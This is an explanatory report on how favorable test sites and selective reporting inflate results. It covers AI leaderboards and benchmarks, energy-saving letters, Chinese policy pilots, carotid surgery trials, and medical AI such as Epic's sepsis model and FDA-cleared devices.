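*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) measured the effect on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer. It reports that some companies could test several versions there privately and publish only the best score, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097,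 with nine models in between. Both differences are within the margins of error, so a company can gain from chance by picking the higher score. The paper also simulates larger numbers of versions, but its estimates of the gain are inconsistent (about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another), so the live experiment is more informative.

Closely related models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing 27 versions of one model gives a developer fewer than 27 independent chances at a high score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related versions could be equivalent to anywhere from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. They also examined 394 cases on a different leaderboard in which one model ranked just above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small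 to be statistically significant even if the company had tried only one version. Accounting for hidden selection could therefore remove the statistical significance of at most three leads.

The developer's choice of prompt can have a similar effect. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with a range of plausible prompts. Most models' reported scores were above their median score across those prompts. The researchers point out that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. A user who copies that prompt may also get the reported performance, so the inflation mainly affects people who write their own.

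Selective reporting is often hard to tell from ordinary correction. When OpenAI announced Astra in September 2026, it first gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2 percent, then changed this to 2 percent, and had changed it back by the next evening. OpenAI told Forlini that it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates, and some of its other changes raised the scores of Anthropic's models. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need a record of every test OpenAI ran and, ideally, a plan written beforehand for which results to publish.

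### The same model, tested by two parties

If developers' reporting flatters their models, their scores should be higher than other people's scores for the same model on the same benchmark. *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) compares 194 such pairs of scores across 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average. SPAR, the research fellowship behind the project, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.51 to 6.55 points.

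The average may hide a lot of variation. SPAR's *How We Built This*, which explains the method, calls a gap of 0.2 points typical, which fits an average of 5.0 only if a minority of pairs have very large gaps. It also mentions an audit that found 27 methodological problems in the project, including a bias toward reasoning models in choosing which versions to compare.

Epoch AI, a research group, found much closer agreement. It ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers, and no result differed significantly from the published score. Each comparison was weak, because it could have detected only a gap of at least about four to six points. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers themselves, and these averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. That difference could be due to chance and is well below 5.0 points.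 Developers may inflate their scores more on some benchmarks than on others, or the 5.0-point figure may partly reflect differences in method.

A gap between a developer's score and an outside tester's doesn't show that the developer's is wrong. The three scores for one model in *Rufus-Air* differ by more than three points, and none came from the model's developer. An outside tester may use the model badly, with a poor prompt or too little time to reason. Reuel, Chim and colleagues found that when several organizations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of 181 cases. Such differences can go in either direction, and the 5 percent threshold doesn't account for chance variation.

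Such comparisons are also rare. In the same data, 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found a third-party evaluation in 8 of 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Safety benchmarks do somewhat better than others, with only 0.8 percent of results coming from developers alone, compared with 15.1 percent for benchmarks of AI agents.

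Even if the developer's and the outsider's scores matched perfectly, that would not test the second premise, because both ran the same benchmark. If its questions are easier than real use, both will make the same error. These studies can detect favorable settings and selective reporting, but to detect a favorable choice of test, the outsider would have to choose different questions or clinics. Most of the scores also measure ability rather than safety, so a five-point gap can't be converted into a rate of harm.

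### What readers do with the figure

Readers may already discount what developers tell them. Some of the benchmark builders whom Li and colleagues interviewed doubted that published safety benchmarks mean much, and one worried that they could give developers a false sense of safety. But the interviewees in industry could use internal tests and user logs, which a rural clinic doesn't have when it decides whether to buy the assistant. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues say that people commonly rely on reported results when deciding whether to adopt a system, partly because this requires no computing of their own. They offer this as background and did not test it.

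An experiment could show whether clinic managers discount the 1.5 percent failure rate from the twelve city clinics, and by how much. Researchers could give managers that figure, describe the tested clinics to half of them, and ask each manager to forecast the rate at their own clinic. They could then compare the forecasts with the rates that later occurred. Some managers might discount the figure too heavily and turn down a tool that its developer had tested in difficult places.

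## First sites and later sites in social programs and medical trials

Opower, an American company, ran the energy-saving program that Allcott studied. On behalf of electric utilities, it mailed households a two-page Home Energy Report. Each report compared the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbors in houses of similar size and suggested ways to use less. Almost every utility left a random control group without reports, so Allcott could compare the program's effect at the first sites with its effect at later ones. By February 2013, Opower had started 111 of these trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States.

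### A forecast from ten sites

Results should have carried over easily from one place to another in this program, because the letters were nearly identical everywhere, they needed no trained staff at the receiving end, and only about 0.6 percent of households opted out in the first year. The first ten trials included 508,295 households in different parts of the country. Allcott used detailed data on those households to forecast the average effect at the next 101 sites, then compared his forecasts with the actual results.

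| | Reduction in electricity use |
|---|---|
| Measured at the first ten sites | 1.67% |
| Forecast for later sites, reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones | 1.66% |
| Forecast for later sites, using a regression on household characteristics | 1.92% |
| Measured at the next 101 sites | 1.26% |

Before rounding, the forecasts were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high, or about one third and one half of the true effect. In a national program, errors of that size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

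The regression did worse than no adjustment. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and they were much more common at the later sites than at the first ten. The regression therefore raised the forecast by about 0.24 points, while differences that the household data did not capture lowered the real effect. When Allcott made a separate forecast for each later site, the forecasts did not correlate with the results.

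The effect ranged from 0.50 percent at the weakest site to 2.63 percent at the strongest, far more variation than sampling error could explain. All of the first 11 sites had an effect of at least 1.34 percent, while 67 of the next 100 fell below that level. The 46 sites that started after January 2012 averaged 1.05 percent. Before Opower's trials, academic researchers had tested the idea by hanging neighbor comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb. The effects there were three to six times as large as at Opower's first ten sites.

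These results support the premise that early sites can be unusually favorable. But they measure the size of a benefit, so they are relevant to comparative claims rather than to absolute failure rates.

### How the early sites came to be favorable

Utilities chose some of the favorable sites deliberately. Households that use a lot of electricity have more to cut, and many utilities mailed them first. Each later group of customers at a utility saved on average 0.091 percentage points less than the one before. About a third of this decline disappears once Allcott accounts for customers' electricity use.

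Nobody seems to have planned the differences between one utility and another. Opower's founders started with personal contacts and cold calls, and approached 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. Neither the founders nor the utilities had much idea where the letters would work best. But utilities in wealthy, environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters.

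Investor-owned utilities mostly waited to adopt the program until others had shown that it worked and states had tightened their conservation rules. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they trusted the utility less or paid less attention to its mail.

Other influences made the tested sites look worse than average. Large utilities were more likely to take part, and the letters seem to have been less effective there, possibly because city residents are less likely to know their neighbors. By 2013, investor-owned utilities made up 74 percent of Opower's partners but only 19 percent of all large utilities, which by itself would make the trials understate the national effect. On balance, though, the trials still overstated it. The average from all 111 trials implies national savings of $1.80 billion in the first year, while adjusting for each utility's characteristics lowers the estimate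 to $1.45 billion. Even that may be too high, since those characteristics explain less than a third of the decline between early and late sites.

Allcott does not think the utilities made a mistake. If a utility can mail only some of its customers, or doubts that the letters will work, it gets the most for its money by starting with the customers most likely to respond.

### Policy trials in China

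Opower is only one program, but *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) examines how sites were chosen for hundreds of government trials. Since the 1980s, China's central government has often tried a policy in a few provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to adopt it nationally. The 2021 working paper of the same title uses 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such trials between 1980 and 2020, on subjects from carbon trading to farm insurance. The government adopted about 54 percent of the policies nationally.

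For each trial, Wang and Yang compared GDP per person in the places that took part and the places that did not, using figures from the year before the trial began. When a province had picked the counties, they compared those counties only with others in the same province. About a quarter of the trials had a single site, too few for a statistical test, so they pooled each of these with four others.

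In 80.7 percent of the trials, the test sites were richer on average than the other places. The difference was statistically significant at the 10 percent level in 50.5 percent of trials, whereas random selection would produce a significant difference in about 10 percent. The pattern also held for population and local government revenue.

The central government had not asked for richer sites. The commission that oversees many of the trials describes a balanced distribution of sites as the most important criterion. One innocent explanation is that richer places have better administrators, who can cope with complicated trials. But trials run by a single ministry favored rich places slightly more than complicated trials that involved several. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the imbalance to conflicting incentives within the government:

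- Taking part in a successful trial was associated with a 22.3 percent increase in a local politician's chance of promotion, and cities whose leaders had better promotion prospects joined more trials.
- When a new minister had previously worked in a province, that ministry sent 28.8 percent more trials there.

The central government also avoided places with recent unrest, which suggests that it cared about political stability as well as representativeness.

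Local officials also tried harder during a trial. Each additional trial raised local spending in the relevant policy area by about 5 percent, and by more where the leader had strong career incentives. Places that adopted the policy after it went national showed no such increase. This is reactivity, a change in behavior that the test itself causes, and it can make a policy look better even at a typical site. A developer might likewise put extra effort into a pilot clinic by sending its own engineers to help.

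### What the government made of the results

China's central government apparently gave policies credit for good local circumstances when it judged trials, rather than allowing for rich sites and extra effort. Wang and Yang tested this by studying changes in local circumstances that had nothing to do with the policy. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for development, and their earnings depend partly on the slope of their land and on national interest rates. If a windfall from these factors doubled a test county's land revenue in a given year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. A change of local leader during a trial had a similar effect. If the new leader's career incentives were stronger by one standard deviation, the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points.

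This is some of the best evidence that readers fail to correct for favorable test conditions, because it records real decisions by people with decades of practice. But in that political system, ministries had their own reasons to want a trial to succeed, so a hospital buying software may be more skeptical.

Policies that went national had 74 percent less effect on local economic growth after the rollout than during the trials. Site selection can't explain all of this drop. The government tended to adopt policies that had done well in their trials, and some of those had been lucky, so their measured effects would probably have fallen even if the government had picked sites at random. The loss of extra spending would reduce the effects further.

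One reform shows more clearly how testing a policy in rich places can hide its harm to poorer ones. Between 2003 and 2013, more than 1,100 counties joined a trial that put them directly under their provinces instead of city governments and gave them more control over their finances. The first counties to join were much richer than the rest. Richer counties benefited from the reform, while economic growth worsened in poorer ones. Wang and Yang estimate that extending it to the whole country would have had a net effect of about zero. Officials who saw only the early results would have had good reason to adopt it, but the trial later included poorer counties, and the reform never became national policy.

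### Unusual sites with ordinary results

Test sites can differ greatly from other places without producing misleading results. Allcott compared microfinance institutions, which make small loans to poor people. Of these, 35 had worked with researchers on randomized trials and 1,868 had not. The two groups differed significantly on six of eight characteristics. The research partners had an average of 850,000 borrowers, compared with 50,000 at the others. The partners were also older, made smaller loans and had fewer staff per borrower.

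However, Wang and Yang cite a 2021 study by Gechter and Meager that found limited site selection bias in trials of microcredit and conditional cash payments organized by two large research networks. One possible reason is that a lender's size or age has little to do with how a loan affects a borrower. Wang and Yang also cite DellaVigna and Kim (2021), who found limited positive selection among the American states that lead in adopting new policies.

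Nobody could determine whether the job training sites gave typical results. The American evaluators had planned to draw sites at random from 20 groups defined by size, region and program quality, but they ended up with 16 willing sites out of 200. With so many refusals, the 16 could easily have been unusual. But because each site had only about 270 people in the study, researchers could not rule out that the program had the same effect everywhere. The economist James Heckman called the evidence on whether the results applied nationally "indirect" and "hardly decisive". An AI pilot with a few hundred patients at each clinic could have the same problem, since rare failures would give its developer little evidence of how much the clinics differ.

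These mixed findings matter to a buyer who must choose between a rigorous trial elsewhere and rougher local evidence. For Opower, the trial elsewhere was the better guide. At the first ten sites, comparisons of electricity use before and after the letters suggested savings of about 2.9 percent, while randomized trials there showed 1.67 percent. That error of about 1.2 points was much larger than the error from applying the early trials to later sites. But Pritchett and Sandefur, in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, found the opposite for several common policies in poor countries, covering microcredit, migration and education. Non-experimental evidence from the same setting was more accurate in their comparisons than experimental evidence from elsewhere.

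The size of the effect may be part of the reason. Opower's letters changed electricity use by less than 2 percent, and a mild winter can change it by more. If an AI tool halved missed diagnoses, the effect would be easier to detect without a control group, provided the clinic had counted its misses accurately beforehand.

### Carotid surgery in trials and in practice

Medical trials give more direct evidence about harm. Carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a diseased artery in the neck, can prevent a stroke, but some patients die from the operation itself. The benefit therefore depends on how safely surgeons perform it. Two large American trials found that the operation reduced strokes and deaths in selected patients, and its use nearly doubled afterward.

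Hospitals had to demonstrate excellence to take part. *An analysis of perioperative surgical mortality and morbidity* (Young, Moore and colleagues, 1996) reports that surgeons in ACAS, the trial of patients without symptoms, had to have performed at least 12 of these operations a year. To see how patients fared in ordinary practice, Wennberg and colleagues (1998) examined the records of all 113,300 patients who had the operation in 1992 and 1993 under Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for people over 65.

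| Setting | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|
| ACAS trial, patients without symptoms | 0.1% |
| NASCET trial, patients with symptoms | 0.6% |
| Medicare patients at the 86 hospitals that took part in the trials | 1.4% |
| Medicare patients at other hospitals performing many of these operations | 1.7% |
| Medicare patients at other hospitals performing an average number | 1.9% |
| Medicare patients at other hospitals performing few | 2.5% |

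Chance does not explain the low death rates in the trials. In ACAS, 721 patients had the operation, so a rate of 0.1 percent means about one death. With so few deaths, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.8 percent, still well below 1.4 percent.

The choice of hospitals explains only part of the gap. The confidence intervals that Wennberg and colleagues give imply that most patients outside the trial hospitals went to high-volume ones, so the average death rate across non-trial hospitals was probably about 1.8 percent. On that estimate, two thirds to three quarters of the gap between the trials and non-trial hospitals already existed within the trial hospitals, where Medicare patients died at a higher rate than trial participants.

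The trials may have had healthier patients, better surgeons or closer supervision. *A literature review on the representativeness of randomized controlled trial samples* (Kennedy-Martin, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) covers 52 studies that compared patients in drug trials with ordinary patients in cardiology, mental health and cancer. In 37 of them, the researchers concluded that the trial patients were unrepresentative or that the differences might limit how far the results applied. These patients were selected within each site, so choosing hospitals at random would not make them representative.

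But the hospital also mattered. After adjusting for other factors, Wennberg and colleagues found that the risk of death at trial hospitals was 43 percent lower than at hospitals that did few of these operations, but only 15 percent lower than at high-volume hospitals (confidence interval 0 to 31 percent). For some patients and hospitals, drugs might therefore have been a better choice than the operation, even though the trials had favored it.

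The gap narrowed over time but did not disappear. According to *Surgeon case volume and 30-day mortality after carotid endarterectomy* (2015), mortality among Medicare patients fell from 1.40 percent in 2001–2002 to 1.17 percent in 2007–2008, still high compared with the trials. Patients were more likely to die if their surgeon had performed fewer than ten of these operations in the previous year.

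### Hospitals that run trials

Carotid surgery could be an unusual case, so Allcott also compared American hospitals that had hosted trials of any kind with those that had not. Of 4,653 hospitals, 1,722 had hosted at least one drug trial and 1,265 at least one trial of a procedure such as surgery or radiation. Hospitals that had hosted procedure trials averaged 256 more beds and about 8,700 more operations a year than those that had not. They were also more often in cities and in higher-income counties.

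Trial hospitals were better on some measures of quality and worse on others. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which puts all the measures on the same scale.

| Measure | Hospitals with drug trials | Hospitals with procedure trials |
|---|---|---|
| Following recommended steps in surgical care | 0.35 better | 0.33 better |
| Deaths from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia | 0.34 better | 0.37 better |
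| Communication with patients | 0.36 worse | 0.23 worse |
| Conditions that patients acquire in the hospital | 0.13 worse | 0.14 worse |
| Six kinds of complication | 0.21 worse | 0.25 worse |

Allcott notes that the higher complication rates may reflect sicker patients rather than worse care, but either would raise the absolute failure rate. An evaluator who used trial hospitals to estimate rates elsewhere would overstate complications and understate deaths from heart attacks. Testing a system at prestigious hospitals can therefore bias a safety estimate in either direction, depending on which harm the evaluator counts.

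Poor communication with patients could also affect a diagnostic assistant. If doctors at a famous hospital explain less and patients tell them less in return, the assistant may have worse information there than at a small hospital.

### How trialists choose hospitals

People who run medical trials seldom choose hospitals because they are representative. In *Centre Selection for Clinical Trials and the Generalisability of Results*, Gheorghe, Roberts and colleagues (2013) reviewed the plans for 129 publicly funded British trials, which together aimed to recruit more than 317,000 people. Only 60 percent of the plans gave any reason for the choice of hospitals or clinics, and 24 percent mentioned diversity or representativeness. Only two trials drew their sites at random from a list.

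Gheorghe and colleagues also surveyed 70 people who work on trials. Asked what makes a site desirable in current practice, 87 percent chose the ability to recruit patients. A representative patient population was chosen by 33 percent, though 57 percent thought it *should* be among the main considerations. Forty-one percent said it matters in practice whether the staff know the lead investigator, but only 6 percent thought it should.

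These answers describe how trialists choose sites but don't show how the choice affects results. A site that recruits well probably has many patients and organized staff, which would tend to favor the treatment. Some trialists required sites to have experience with the treatment, but others looked for sites that had none, which could make a difficult treatment look worse. All the trials in the review were publicly funded and meant to inform national policy. Gheorghe and colleagues suspect that representativeness may get even less attention in trials sponsored by drug companies.

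AI developers face many of the same practical pressures as publicly funded researchers. If those researchers rarely choose representative sites, a company is unlikely to do so without a deliberate effort.

### Surgery, drugs and software

How far these findings apply to AI depends on why results vary between sites. An operation depends on the surgeon in a way that a drug's chemistry doesn't depend on the prescriber. Allcott considers hospital characteristics "almost certainly more important" for procedures than for drugs. Gheorghe and colleagues similarly think the choice of sites matters most for treatments other than drugs, because results can depend on staff expertise and on how many patients a hospital treats. Neither study measured how much larger the differences are for procedures.

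By this standard, a diagnostic assistant is more like surgery than like a drug, because a nurse has to enter the right symptoms, notice the warning and recognize bad advice. A program that reads a scan and sends a score straight to the patient's record depends less on its operators, though someone still has to take a good scan and act on the score.

Opower's letters are a reason not to rely too much on this distinction. They needed no skilled operator, and their content was as consistent as most software, yet their effect was about five times as large at the strongest site as at the weakest. Much of the variation seems to have come from differences among recipients. A chatbot used at home has no trained operator either, so differences between users could be enough to make its results vary.

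The bias could also reverse for AI, because a model brings the same training to a small clinic as to a large hospital, while a surgeon who rarely performs an operation gets little practice. A pilot at excellent clinics will understate the model's benefit if the model replaces expertise that weaker clinics lack, but overstate it if staff need expertise to use the model well. Allcott considered both possibilities for the energy letters, since a utility's other conservation programs could either strengthen or duplicate their effect, and found no clear influence in either direction. A developer could get an early indication of which applies by comparing how much the model helps experienced and inexperienced staff within the same pilot.

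### Whether ratios carry over

Relative effects often vary less than absolute ones, so a developer might claim only that the assistant halves the rural clinic's miss rate, without forecasting the rate itself. According to Gheorghe and colleagues, medical researchers have traditionally made a similar assumption, that a treatment's relative effect is constant across settings, although others have challenged this. Forecasts of relative effects can also be too high. Allcott's forecasts for the Opower trials were in percentages and still overshot by a third or more.

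A ratio might change between sites if an intervention has separate good and bad effects. Carotid surgery prevents some strokes but causes some deaths, and the death rate depends heavily on where the surgery is done. The diagnostic assistant may also correct some of the staff's mistakes while leading them into new ones.

Suppose the assistant corrects 60 percent of the staff's misses at every site. In the city clinics, unaided staff miss a serious condition in 3 percent of visits, so its corrections lower the rate to 1.2 percent. The assistant's bad advice causes new misses in 0.3 percent of visits, because the staff catch most of its errors. The total miss rate is then 1.5 percent, half the rate without the assistant.

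In the rural clinic, unaided staff miss a serious condition in 8.2 percent of visits. If the assistant again corrected 60 percent of these misses, 3.3 percent would remain. But if overworked nurses accept more of its bad advice, new misses might occur in 2.5 percent of visits, bringing the total to 5.8 percent, a reduction of about 30 percent instead of 50. If new misses occurred in 4.9 percent of visits, the assistant would not reduce the overall miss rate.

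A developer could make its results easier to apply elsewhere by reporting corrected misses and new misses separately. A buyer could then start from the reported correction rate and check how often its own staff follow bad advice.

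## Medical AI inside and outside the hospitals that tested it

External validation is the most direct check on whether a diagnostic model fails more often at some sites than at others. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, define it as testing on data from a different cohort, site or dataset. They don't count tests on a held-back portion of the development data, however large that portion is.

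Pinto Neto and Pinho reviewed 264 studies of models that detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, gait, brain scans and other data. The median accuracy was 95.3 percent, but only 20 of the studies (7.6 percent) included an external validation, which tests a model on data from outside the source used to develop it. In ten cases the reviewers could compare a model's internal and external results within the same study, and the external result was worse in eight.

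### How much accuracy falls

Researchers often score these models by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 86 deep-learning radiology algorithms. On outside data, 81 percent of the algorithms were less accurate, and AUC fell by at least 0.10 for nearly a quarter. If outside data were no harder, only about half would be expected to do worse by chance. Some of the excess may come from luck, since researchers are more likely to publish a model that scored well on its first test, and a lucky score tends to fall on any new data, even from the same hospital.

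Suleman and colleagues then looked for newer studies of models that read CT or MRI scans. They found six, published from 2022 to 2025, that reported results both inside and outside the hospitals that tested the models.

| Task | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or neither, chest CT | AUC 0.91 | AUC 0.90 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.91 |
| Cancer, MRI (another model) | AUC 0.92 | AUC 0.88 |
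| Multiple sclerosis lesions, MRI | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.93 |
| Cancer spread to bone, CT | 92.3% accurate | 91.1% accurate |
| Neck fractures, CT | 94% of healthy patients cleared | 70% of healthy patients cleared |

Most of these drops are small, and two of the models performed almost the same as before. The exception is the fracture model. When researchers tried it on older trauma patients, its false alarms rose from 6 to 30 percent of patients without fractures, though it caught about as many real fractures as before (86 percent, compared with 85). The 30 percent figure comes from only 50 patients, so the true rate could be quite different.

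The chest CT model shows the opposite problem. Its AUC was only 0.01 lower outside the hospitals that tested it, but the share of positive cases it missed rose by more than a third, from 12.1 percent to 16.6 percent. It also raised fewer false alarms outside. A hospital might be able to reduce the missed cases by changing the score at which the model raises an alert, but a buyer who looked only at the AUC wouldn't know this was needed.

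### Overfitting, easy hospitals and hard outside tests

An invented example shows that the drop in performance outside the test hospitals combines several errors, so it does not measure site selection bias alone.

| Where someone measures the model | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Held-back records from the developer's hospitals | 1.0% |
| New patients at the same hospitals | 1.4% |
| The average hospital in the target population | 2.0% |
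| The outside hospital that runs the external validation | 3.0% |

The outside hospital would report that the miss rate had tripled, an increase of 2.0 points. Of that increase, 0.4 points come from overfitting or leaked test data and would have appeared at the developer's own hospitals too. Another 1.0 point arises because the outside hospital is harder than average. Only the remaining 0.6 points are the error from treating the developer's hospitals as typical.

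Even that 0.6 may arise because the developer's hospitals are easy for any model, or because this model learned their particular scanners and practices. Researchers could separate the two causes by training a second model at the outside hospital and testing both models in both places. If both do better at the developer's hospitals, those hospitals are easier. If each does better where it was trained, the models have learned the specifics of their training hospitals.

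The multiple sclerosis study hints at how much training can matter. The model's AUC on the outside data was 0.933 when researchers added computer-generated lesions to the training scans and 0.836 when they didn't. Both versions were tested on the same patients, so the difficulty of the outside site can't explain the difference. Suleman and colleagues also saw smaller drops in models trained on data from several hospitals.

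Outside testers also choose their cases. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists examination?* (2022), Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues tested a commercial X-ray tool on ten mock versions of a British specialist exam. They chose the 300 images to be at least as hard as those in the real exam, and about half showed an abnormality.

The tool was right on 79.5 percent of the images it could read. If the 41 images it couldn't read count as wrong, the figure is 68.7 percent, but many of those showed spines, skulls or abdomens, which the manufacturer doesn't sell the tool to read. The mock exams also seem to have been hard. The 26 radiologists who took them averaged about 85 percent, though all had passed the real exam, which requires 90 percent, in the previous year. The 68.7 percent figure probably understates the tool's accuracy on ordinary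 X-rays.

### Epic's sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of a commercial model performing worse than its developer reported. Epic sells electronic record systems to American hospitals, and its model warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three outside studies, one of which covered nine hospital systems, and found an AUC of 0.65 (95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70).

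An AUC of 0.65 can mean many missed patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that in one outside test, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

The model's accuracy varied widely around this average from one hospital to another. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could get the accuracy that Epic reported, but Epic's reported range was at the top of what outside evaluators found. We would expect this pattern if a developer tested at favorable sites.

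Overfitting would produce much the same pattern, and a difference in scoring might too. The model updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay, so an evaluator can count each patient once, using the highest score, or count every prediction separately. The two methods can give different AUCs for the same patients. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

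Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four major American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, well above the average from outside tests of the first version. Results still varied a lot between institutions, and staff received many alerts about patients who didn't have sepsis. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients, and note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. The model may also perform differently at a small rural hospital than it did in these four major health systems.

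Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions came much closer to its reported performance in outside studies than the sepsis model did. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 from one site, and five outside studies averaged 0.70, although three of the five had serious risks of bias. Epic had tested the sepsis model at three sites, so the number of test sites would have been a poor guide to which model's reported figure to trust.

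### What the regulator's files show

Most medical AI has not been tested by outsiders as thoroughly as Epic's models, so buyers often have to rely on what the developer told the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a short summary for most devices it authorizes. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examines the public files on 903 AI devices authorized up to August 2024.

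| What the file reports | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical study using past records | 193 | 21% |
| A clinical study following new patients, without randomization | 41 | 5% |
| A randomized study | 12 | 1% |
| A clinical study of unstated design | 259 | 29% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 24% |
| Nothing either way | 180 | 20% |

About 97 percent of the devices were cleared through 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This doesn't always require new tests on patients. Even when a company did run a clinical study, the file often omits details a buyer would need. Only 183 files reported the share of sick patients the device caught, and fewer than a quarter of the studies gave results by age. A buyer with mostly elderly patients couldn't reweight the results of the other studies to match those patients.

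Developers do now report testing at more places. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had a language model read 1,227 FDA summaries from 1995 to 2025. The share that mentioned more than one test site rose from 20 percent to over 50 percent, while the share that mentioned following new patients stayed near 10 percent. (The language model agreed with human readers about multiple sites in 86 to 90 percent of the files they checked.)

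Cost may explain both trends, since a company can buy old scans from five hospitals for less than it would spend running a study in one. Testing at more sites helps, but five hospitals that a company picked for their well-kept archives can all be unusual in the same way. Tests on old scans also don't involve staff, so they can't show whether doctors at a busy hospital notice the device's warnings.

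Studies that follow patients seem to take place mostly at strong hospitals. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. They linked 34 devices to trials. Industry led 32 of the trials, and only three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. They write that most trials took place at single academic centers or well-resourced health systems. Their table of trial characteristics doesn't classify the hospitals, so the size of that majority is unclear, but the description fits the large urban hospitals that Allcott found hosting medical trials in general.

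The count of 34 is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any trial without a link. In a smaller set of devices, Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 with randomized studies or studies of new patients. By either count, more than nine in ten devices have no public record of such a study.

### Recalls

If weak testing lets faulty devices through, devices without clinical studies should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times, and 43 percent of those recalls came within a year of authorization. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Devices with no reported validation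 had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar difference in the raw figures for 903 devices. The recall rate was 2.6 percent for devices with a clinical study, 7.8 percent for those without one, and 7.2 percent for those whose file didn't indicate whether there was one.

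That difference shrank considerably when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device that includes hardware, they estimate a 3.7 percent chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without one. The uncertainty in each estimate is much larger than the gap between them. Devices whose files didn't mention a study had a recall hazard 1.39 times that of devices with one, but the interval (0.84 to 3.52) is consistent with no difference. The researchers' method shrinks weak effects toward zero, so it may hide a modest real effect.

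Whether a device included hardware mattered much more. Companies recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1 percent of software-only devices. A scanner can have a faulty cable, which external validation of its algorithm would not find.

Li, He and colleagues looked at reports of malfunctions and injuries instead of recalls. At any given time, devices with clinical testing were less than half as likely to receive their first report as devices without it (hazard ratio 0.43, interval 0.24 to 0.75). They call this analysis exploratory, partly because hospitals and companies report problems unevenly.

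These three results point the same way, but they all start from the FDA's list of AI devices, so they aren't independent confirmations. They also can't show that missing studies *cause* recalls. A company that skips a clinical study may cut other corners, and those may lead to the recall.

Recall counts also don't measure how often devices fail, because someone has to notice a fault before a device is recalled, and that is more likely when thousands of hospitals use it. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in their data but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. They suggest that investors push these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that these companies have more customers to find the faults.

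The bigger limitation for the question of site selection is that these studies compare devices that had a clinical study with devices that had none, rather than devices tested at favorable hospitals with devices tested at typical ones. Their results would therefore look the same whether or not developers choose easy sites. A better study would draw a random sample of authorized devices and compare the accuracy reported in each FDA file with the device's accuracy at a random sample of the hospitals that bought it.

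### AI Consult in Nairobi

The two studies of AI Consult, the tool in the Nairobi clinics, examined patient outcomes as well as accuracy. Penda Health, which owns the clinics, developed AI Consult with the supplier of its record system, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, the model checks the notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

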